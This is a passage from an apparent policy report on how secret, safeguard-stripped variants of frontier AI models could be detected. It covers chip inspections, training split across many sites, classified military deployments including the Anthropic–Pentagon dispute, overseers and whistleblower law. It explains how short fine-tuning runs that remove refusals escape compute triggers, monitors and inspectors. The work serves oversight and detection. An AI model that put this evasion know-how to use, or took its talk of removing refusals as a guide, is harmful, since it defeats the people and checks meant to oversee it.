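Next, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Each chip should sign a random number with its secret key, which a replica could not do. If 256 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 54% chance of including at least one missing chip, and a sample of about 1,200 a 95% chance. This method can't find chips that the state left off the list. To look for those, they would choose racks at random and compare every chip in them with the list.

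Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and controls at the exits, so that nobody can move chips between visits without leaving evidence. Inspectors could also put seals on the racks. A broken seal proves that somebody opened a rack, but staff in a working data center often open racks for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days (cited in Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 failures a day. The operator would have to record each repair, and the inspectors would have to compare the records with the video.

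To cover more than the declared sites, an agreement could allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places suspected of undeclared activity. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011, according to Rahman. A government can still refuse entry, particularly to military sites.

Short-notice inspections are useful for finding large clusters because nobody can remove 100,000 chips and their cooling equipment overnight. The cluster is evidence whether or not it is training a model when inspectors arrive. Inspectors are very unlikely to catch a short run in progress, however. If they visit a site at one random moment each year, they have about a 42% chance of arriving during a five-month run, but only a one in 105,000 chance of arriving during a five-minute run.

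### Beside a running rack

An inspector beside a running rack can count the chips, read their serial numbers and follow the cables to see how the machines are connected. The heat and noise show that the machines are busy. With a trustworthy power meter and enough time, the inspector might also be able to tell training from inference.

An inspector can't tell from the hardware which model is being trained or for what purpose. A rack being used to remove a model's refusals looks the same as one being used to improve a model's Portuguese. The inspector also can't tell who ordered the job or whether someone has copied the resulting weights to another site.

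To learn more, the inspector needs access to the computers, for example to check a signed hash of the weights or test the model with high-risk prompts. Even if the model refuses those prompts, an unrestricted copy might be on another drive. An agreement would have to guarantee this access, since many operators would resist it.

### Training across many small sites

Searching for large buildings assumes that large training runs happen in them. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could instead spread a large run over many sites, each too small to require registration, although this would cost more than using one site. Rahman then rates six countermeasures:

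| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |
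| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real secret project. But the reasoning behind the high rating for chip tracking is convincing. Training across many sites wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips in total, and more of them have to be missing from the registry. The main gap is that many chips already in use don't support location checks.

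The same inefficiency helps whistleblower programs, because more sites need more people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the project. These programs are rated low against states because it is hard to reach workers in another country, where the government running the project also controls the police.

Limiting internet speeds could hinder a company, but Rahman rejects this option because the limits would also have to apply to ordinary households. Monitoring internet traffic rates poorly because most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data is moving and where it goes. Challenge inspections rate in the middle, although one successful visit could produce evidence that leads to other sites.

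The ratings apply to pre-training. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that nobody would need more than one small site.

### From a secret cluster to a company's own

In Case C, a state that trained a model on 100,000 H100s in one place would need about 120 MW of power for the chips and their servers, and more for cooling. The Federation of American Scientists says most data centers take 18 to 30 months to complete, so satellites could photograph the construction many times. Other governments could then ask for a challenge inspection.

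The evidence becomes much weaker if better algorithms let the state use only about 3,700 H100s. These would draw only about 4.5 MW and could fit in an existing data center. Missing chips might then be a better lead than satellite images, unless the state made its own chips or bought them before anyone kept a registry.

Case B is harder still. Images might reveal the agency's data center, and sales records might show roughly how many chips it has, but an intelligence or defense agency has many other uses for AI chips. The 256 chips for the short run need only about 0.3 MW. Inspectors would have to examine the weights to find the variant, and a state is unlikely to let foreigners do that inside a secret agency.

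In Case A, the public may already know where the company's data centers are and roughly how many chips they hold. The executives don't need to hide or move any hardware. An inspector could check every serial number in the building and find the total correct without detecting that the variant was running.

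## Government, military and classified computing

A computing cluster is classified if people need a security clearance, and usually an official reason as well, to see what it is doing, regardless of who owns the chips. A government can own an unclassified supercomputer that university scientists use, and a commercial cloud company can own classified rooms that most of its employees may not enter. Foreign inspectors would struggle to enter a secret agency, but some officials of the agency's own government have the clearance to do so.

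An agency may run its own cluster, or it may rent chips in a commercial cloud that the government has accredited for secret work, where cloud company employees with security clearances maintain the machines. It may install a developer's finished model on either, and the developer may then be unable to monitor it at all.

### What the laws leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. Under Article 2(3), this exclusion holds for any type of organization, including a contractor working for a defense ministry. If somebody later uses the same system for ordinary police work, the Act applies. Because the exclusion refers to systems, it is less clear how it treats a general-purpose model that a company supplies to a ministry separately. The company still has its duties for the model it sells to the public, but an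 intelligence agency that removes the refusals from its own copy would probably have no duties under the Act.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, countries don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although they should still conduct these in line with international law and their own democratic processes. The article excludes national defense entirely. An intelligence agency should therefore still respect human rights, but the treaty gives no outsider a right to check its models.

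American state laws don't apply to federal agencies either. The US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly, and New York's RAISE Act covers only nongovernmental bodies. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers don't have to assess what an agency lawfully does with their models. A developer that delivers a substantially modified model to the military might still have to publish a report under SB 53, because supplying a third party counts as deployment. But it could redact the report to protect national security, and it would have nothing to report if the agency made the changes itself.

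### Frontier models on classified American networks

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the software company Palantir, Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

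After falling out with Anthropic, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements in May to put technology from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Reflection AI on its secret and top-secret networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer suppliers said approval had gone from taking 18 months or longer to less than three months. Officials gave few details about how the military would use the models, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

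On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael's department was in court with Anthropic at the time. His claims show which companies' models were in use, but not which versions the military had or how it had configured them.

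### Versions for government users

The best public description of a government version of a frontier model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the department's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivery. The contract included Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

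Anthropic can still train a government model to refuse requests, so Claude Gov isn't necessarily unrestricted. Anthropic is probably the outsider best able to recognize a changed model, but it can't see what happens to this one.

Less is known about the other companies' versions. In February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. That could mean looser contract terms, fewer filters around the model or less refusal training, which would have very different effects. Fortune (2026) reported that the department later introduced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified information.

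One document suggests that the department also wanted to change the models' refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract the news site The Intercept obtained from the government called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, it rejected this language, and the final contract doesn't contain it.

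The simplest test for missing safeguards is to check whether a model refuses dangerous prompts, but this test would be weaker if the approved version rarely refused them. The released version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts. If refusals are independent, it would answer three in a row only about 4% of the time (0.34³), so three straight answers would be suspicious. If an approved government version refused only 5% of such prompts, an inspector would need 59 straight answers for similar confidence that something had changed (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Running 59 prompts is easy, but the result would mean much less because the approved version already answers nearly everything.

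Under its agreement with Nvidia, the department can also use the Nemotron models, which are open, so users can inspect and modify them. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes this openness as useful for adapting systems to defense needs. An agency could remove a Nemotron model's refusals without Nvidia's help and without having to tell the company.

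The department has also discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the training would take place in accredited data centers, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a clearance to access it. The department intended to try unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the same plan, but both accounts rely on reporting by MIT Technology Review, so they don't independently confirm it. Neither account establishes that any training on classified data has taken place.

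If the plan goes ahead, fine-tuning on classified clusters will become routine, and a short run that removes safeguards will be one of many similar jobs. The resulting weights would probably be classified, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. Only people with the right clearance could test whether the model still refuses any requests.

### Military use in China

The public evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and procurement notices. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a People's Liberation Army institute, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's open model Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to prevent it once the weights were public. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned models from the Chinese developer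 DeepSeek.

A paper shows that someone built a prototype, and a procurement notice that someone wanted to buy a system, but neither establishes whether the military relies on these models or has removed their safeguards. ChatBIT became known because its developers published their work, and people building a secret variant would have no reason to publish theirs.

### What the Anthropic dispute made public

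In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk.

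The public knows this much because Anthropic objected and then sued. The two sides had been exchanging emails and draft contract terms since December, and newspapers had reported some of the disagreement, citing unnamed sources. The lawsuit put the emails and sworn statements before a judge, whose order quotes them. According to the order, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic had accepted the terms as quietly as those suppliers apparently did, outsiders might have learned very little.

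For the other companies, outsiders have had to rely mainly on a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the department's contracts with four developers, as Biddle reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The pages included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

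The clause about refusals shows that an official document may not establish what the parties agreed to. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the pages was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause had been signed. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate, according to Biddle.

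The dispute was also mostly about contract terms, not the contents of the weights. The department's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The public still doesn't know what the military has asked its models to do, how often the government versions refuse, or whether any agency has altered the weights it received.

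Two courts have since disagreed about whether refusals make a model risky to buy. Both discussed a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and on August 27 it ruled the designation under one law illegal. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law. It counted the refusals as evidence and accepted the department's concern that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

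Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court also found it sufficient that Claude's training could constrain operations, even though Anthropic has no access after deployment. The ruling gives other suppliers a commercial reason to deliver models that refuse less. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably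 agree.

### Officials who are allowed to look

Even the most secret American programs have overseers outside the chain of command. None of these overseers is known to have looked for a secretly altered model, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the kind of work they usually do.

| Overseer | What would prompt it to look | What it may publish | Could it recognize a changed model? |
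|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's inspector general | A complaint, a planned audit or a request from Congress | An unclassified summary, with the full report for cleared readers | Probably, with borrowed specialists |
| Congressional committees | A notice from the agency, a witness or a news report | Very little without the executive branch's agreement | Unlikely without outside help |
| Courts | A lawsuit, a prosecution or a request for a warrant | An opinion with the secret parts removed | Only through expert witnesses |
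| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Usually a request from Congress or a requirement in a law | A public report, sometimes with a classified version | Probably, if the agency gives it access |

Inspectors general are probably the most promising route because they work inside a department and can demand its records without waiting for a scandal. However, the secretary of defense can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans. Congress must then receive an explanation, so stopping an audit leaves evidence. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

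Intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. For especially sensitive covert actions, the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. The secretary of defense can restrict reports about some secret military programs to the senior members of a few committees, who may have no staff cleared to discuss the details. These rules also depend on the agency recognizing that it has something to report. A five-minute fine-tuning job on a model that the committees already know about might not seem like a new activity to anyone.

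Courts are poorly placed to discover undisclosed training runs because they act only when somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that it was certain to affect them. Someone an agency targeted with a secret model would have the same problem. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that contains state secrets. Judges may be reluctant to interfere even in a public dispute. In April 2026, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

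The US Government Accountability Office has technical staff and publishes most of its work, but its access to intelligence activities is limited, and it can't sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. China's armed forces also have auditors and discipline inspectors, but they report to the Central Military Commission, which commands the forces, so they are unlikely to publish evidence against its wishes.

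In the United States, finding out that a second copy of a model exists, and which machine it is on, is probably a much bigger obstacle than lack of skill. The Defense Department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, by comparing its answers to sample prompts with a baseline. If they kept the results and the hash of the approved weights, an inspector general could repeat the tests a year later and see whether anything had changed.

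*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger oversight if the US government comes to run the development of human-level AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject important decisions, and a specialized internal audit team would go beyond standard government oversight. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the project had scaled up its computing by a set amount, and when a model showed certain capabilities. A short training run to remove safeguards would not set off the computing trigger, and it might not set off the capability trigger either, because the model's skills would barely change. A quarterly report could include the modified model if staff had to list every version of the weights, but the people behind the removal could leave it out.

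### What secrecy protects

Governments have good reasons to keep this work secret. An enemy that knew which targets a military model could identify, or which requests it refused, could plan around it. A model that helps defend against biological weapons or analyzes captured hacking tools has to answer questions that a public chatbot should refuse, so an agency may need a version with few refusals for lawful work.

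Secrecy can also protect the model's weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, and everyone who uses them has been through a background check.

Classification prevents most of the outsiders who might notice a misused model variant from seeing it. The developer's engineers, civilian regulators, independent evaluators, journalists and users all lose access. The cleared staff who remain work for the agency or its contractors, and they may face prison if they report to the wrong person. Some of this loss of oversight is avoidable, since an inspector general could check a list of model hashes without learning anything about military plans.

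### A variant inside an agency

In Case B, suppose the agency receives a government version of a frontier model under an ordinary contract. A small team uses 256 chips to remove the model's remaining refusals, and a dozen officials use the modified model to plan illegal surveillance of the president's opponents.

The developer can't see the run or the prompts, and the European and state laws don't cover the agency. If the chips are in an accredited commercial cloud, the cloud company's cleared staff might see that a job ran but would have no reason to question it. The intelligence committees may already know that the agency uses the model, and there is no plaintiff to bring a case to court. That leaves the inspector general, who would need a complaint from someone involved or an audit that happened to include the machine used for the run.

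Even if an inspector found the variant, the agency could say that it needed a model with fewer refusals to analyze terrorist threats. The best evidence of how the agency used it would therefore be the stored prompts. The monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, which could help the inspector choose which ones to read, but only if the agency runs the variant with the monitor on and keeps the records.

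How the agency gets the weights probably affects the chance of discovery more than anything it does with them later. A deal with a willing supplier leaves a classified contract that the public may never see. Compelling an unwilling supplier is much harder to hide, because the company can protest and sue, as Anthropic did. If the agency steals the weights from a foreign developer, the developer may notice, but its government would have no right to inspect the cluster where the weights end up. An agency that starts from an open model leaves no evidence of how it acquired the weights, because downloading one is legal and ordinary.

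## Reporting by employees of AI developers

Most employees of an AI developer need no security clearance, and many work daily on the systems that would train, store or run a secret variant. Insider reporting happens when one of them tells someone outside the group keeping the secret. It is most relevant to Case A, because the executives' colleagues may hear what the variant is for, which power meters and signed hashes cannot show.

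An internal complaint goes to a manager, the company's lawyers, a hotline or the board. It keeps trade secrets inside the company, but in Case A it may reach the people who ordered the variant. A confidential report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator, who may be able to demand records and should keep the employee's name secret. A public disclosure is made to journalists or posted online. Executives would struggle to suppress it, but the employee usually has the least legal protection, and thieves may learn that a valuable file exists.

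### Who might notice

| Staff | What they might see | What they would probably not know |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineers | An unfamiliar job or model on chips they maintain | What it is for |
| Security staff | Somebody copying the weights, or an order from above to relax an access rule | Whether the order had a good reason |
| Data engineers | Training examples that answer requests the public model refuses | Whether the examples are for an approved test model |
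| Evaluation staff | A model that refuses nothing | Who will use it after the tests |
| Finance staff | Chip use charged to a project with no product or customer | Almost anything technical |

Evaluation staff are probably the best placed to notice an undisclosed run, because they know how a helpful-only model behaves and may know which ones the company has approved. But they see such models all the time, so one more might not surprise them. Finance staff would not notice the short removal run, because it costs only about $42. They would have a better chance if executives ran a million copies, which would cost about $600,000 a day at the same rental price. But serving a few users might take only dozens of chips, at about $48 per chip per day.

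### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how people come to report wrongdoing. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was incomplete, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means that 57% of the whistleblowers certainly had a given experience and another 10% might have.

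At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

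Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organization, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This suggests that a complaint that a company does not act on may eventually reach a regulator or a newspaper. This process also takes time. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date was known, it lasted a median of about three years. At this pace, many reports would come too late to prevent harm.

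The study can't show what share of the people who knew about wrongdoing kept quiet, because everyone in the sample reported it successfully. This is an important limit for estimating detection. The cases are also famous, which probably explains some of the low figure for anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. The sample is small, too. Even if it were random, four out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

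*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites the more encouraging figure that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But such figures can include only fraud that was eventually found. They suggest that tips catch more wrongdoing than audits do, but they don't show how much wrongdoing both miss.

### Ten people or a hundred

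Suppose that *n* people know about a secret variant, that each has a probability *p* of reporting it, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the chance is 18% for 10 people and 87% for 100. The 2% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that each person reports | 3 people know | 10 people know | 100 people know |
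|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A short removal run might involve fewer than ten people, so even on these assumptions it would probably stay secret. Pre-training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, so under the formula a leak is almost certain. But there are good reasons to think the formula overestimates the chance of a leak in both cases.

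Executives would choose participants they trust. If ten loyal employees each had a 0.2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 18% to 2%. But selection is imperfect, and taking part does not guarantee silence. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

Employees' decisions about whether to report are not independent either. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the same managers, and if it convinces one of them, it will probably convince most of the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everybody believes the variant is for safety testing and nobody reports it, and a 50% chance that nobody believes this and each person has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2% per person. For ten people, the chance of at least one report falls only from 18% to 17%. For 100 people, it falls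 from 87% to 49%, and adding more people could never raise it above 50%. A convincing cover story therefore lowers the chance of a report most in large projects, where the formula that assumes independence gives the highest chance.

Many employees would see only part of the project. An engineer who restarts a machine running the variant counts among the *n* people who know about it only if the engineer learns what the machine is doing. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the study understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, which makes them more like members of the project team than like an accountant who notices an odd charge. Two employees who have seen different parts of the project might work out its purpose together, if company rules allow them to discuss it.

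Automated research could also reduce *n*. If AI agents prepare the data, launch the job and test the result, two people might do what previously took ten. If each had a 2% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be about 4%.

The chance of a report could also rise if a variant stays in use for years, because employees fall out with their bosses, change jobs and change their minds. Laws and employers can also change *p*, mainly by changing how much reporting harms the person who does it.

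### AI employees who spoke up

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

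In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, point out that almost nobody can prove this was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will judge for themselves why she was fired.

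These cases show that some AI employees will sacrifice a lot to speak out. They are weaker evidence that somebody would expose a secret variant, because nobody in these cases revealed a training run that the company had hidden from its own staff. The letter's signers warned about risks in general, whereas an employee reporting a variant would have to disclose a specific confidential project, probably with some technical detail and perhaps alone.

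Pay at these companies also gives employees a reason to stay silent. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing that the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. An engineer with several years of equity could lose more than a million dollars. Many AI workers in the United States depend on an employer to sponsor their visas, so a dismissal could force them to leave the country before a court hears their case.

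### Legal protection in late 2026

| Rules | Status | What an employee can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities |
| EU AI Act | Reporting channel open | A breach of the act | The European AI Office |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | A breach of federal law, a serious danger or a security lapse | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

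No US federal whistleblower law is specific to employees of AI companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government workers, and most state laws protect people only when they report a violation of the law. New York's law also protects people who report dangers to public health and safety.

SB 53 adds some protection in California, but Sayidali and colleagues think its threshold is too high. A danger must be one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act also lists the ways a model could cause such harm, and a plan by executives to seize power or spy on opponents does not clearly fit any of them. Its whistleblower rules apply only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluation staff would usually qualify, but an accountant or a data engineer might not.

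In some states, an employer can argue that whistleblower law does not protect evaluation staff who report dangers, because reporting them is part of their job. Lawyers call this problem "duty speech". Ganz and Koch want legislators to rule this argument out.

The European AI Office has opened a channel for reports about AI, which Ganz and Koch, who both advised on it, describe as the world's first. The EU's general whistleblowing directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Such deadlines matter because in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report.

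The strongest proposal in the United States is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass a current or former employee or independent contractor for making a protected report. Someone who suffers retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. The bill does not mention equity or visas, although Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity.

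The bill would also prevent contracts from waiving these rights, so a confidentiality agreement could not stop an engineer from going to a regulator or a member of Congress. The bill doesn't list journalists, the public or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. On a plain reading, an Anthropic employee who told METR's team about a secret variant would have no protection under the bill, even though Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team. Ganz and Koch note that international good practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or when authorities have persistently failed to act, but they don't recommend this for American law because it would be unprecedented.

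Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

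Congress could also weaken the existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI models, would give the federal government control over the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That might displace SB 53's whistleblower rules. Trahan has reportedly been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

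### Reporting a variant that breaks no law

Making an unrestricted variant of a model is usually legal, and developers do it for good reasons. Suppose an infrastructure engineer finds a copy of a frontier model on a server missing from the company's inventory. The model refuses nothing, and only three executives use it. The engineer does not know what they use it for.

If a law protected only reports of illegal conduct, the engineer would have to work out which rule the executives had broken. They may have breached SB 53 by ignoring controls promised in the company's published safety framework, or the company may have left the variant out of a risk assessment under the EU's AI Act. But an engineer is unlikely to have studied these documents and might guess wrong.

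The Senate bill's wording would be more useful because it protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken the law. The employee need only reasonably believe that such a failure occurred. Federal law has used the same phrase in its protections for government workers for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not limited it to catastrophes.

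It is harder to say whether the server would count as a specific danger. The company could argue that it keeps similar models for testing, and that a model on a private machine endangers nobody until someone misuses it. The engineer's case would be much stronger with evidence of a purpose, such as a prompt asking for help with an illegal operation.

The bill also protects reports of any security lapse that could let somebody acquire an advanced AI system "by theft or other means", and this protection may suit the engineer's case better. An unlisted server holding a copy of the weights plausibly fits that description, and the engineer would not have to say anything about the executives' intentions. An investigator examining the lapse would find out which model was on the server and who had been using it.

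This would not work if the executives had kept the variant on a listed, well-protected machine and registered it as a test model. The engineer would then need to show a danger, which would again raise the question of the variant's purpose.

### Rewards and a whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. It would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, protect people who receive threats, and advise employees who aren't sure whether what they have seen is a violation. Advice would be particularly helpful to employees who have seen only part of the evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, already offers such advice on a small scale by letting insiders question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

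Ganz and Koch put less emphasis on a new institution. They would let existing authorities that have enough technical expertise, such as state attorneys general, handle reports. They also want every AI company to run an anonymous internal reporting channel that is independent of its executives and lawyers, ideally under the board. In Case A, a direct channel to the board would be much better than one to a manager.

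The proposals differ most on money. Ganz and Koch concentrate on compensating whistleblowers for what they lose. Beri and Baker also want to reward them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. The SEC's program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Because AI employees have more to lose, Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for them unless the penalties are very large.

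A reward of 10–30% of the fine would be small under current American penalties. In California, the maximum fine for one violation would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, at most about six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would yield $150–450 million. California's act, the EU's act and the Senate bill don't offer such rewards. Legal 500 mentions the False Claims Act, which can pay people who expose fraud against the federal government, but a secret variant would qualify only if it involved such fraud.

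If rewards are a percentage of the penalty, an employee who exposed a dangerous but legal model variant would get nothing, however valuable the information was, because there would be no penalty. A fixed payment for significant safety information would avoid this, but officials would have to decide what counts as significant. Rewards tied to penalties might also tempt an employee to wait until the offense, and the fine, had grown.

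Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than the chance that one succeeds, because companies would gain little from obeying the rules if investigators often punished innocent ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, but somebody had to read them, and with a staff of 30 to 50 that comes to about 500 or more per person.

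An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, because there are few frontier developers, but each could be harder to judge. A false accusation about a secret variant might look true at first, because investigators could check the server named in the report and find a model that refuses nothing, which the company had made for legitimate testing. A rival could exploit this to tie the company up in an investigation.

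Protection from retaliation can also encourage strategic reports. Ganz and Koch want the law to presume that any dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer has clear and convincing evidence of another reason. This presumption would help honest employees, who can rarely prove why they were fired, but it would also give employees who expect to be fired a reason to report something first.

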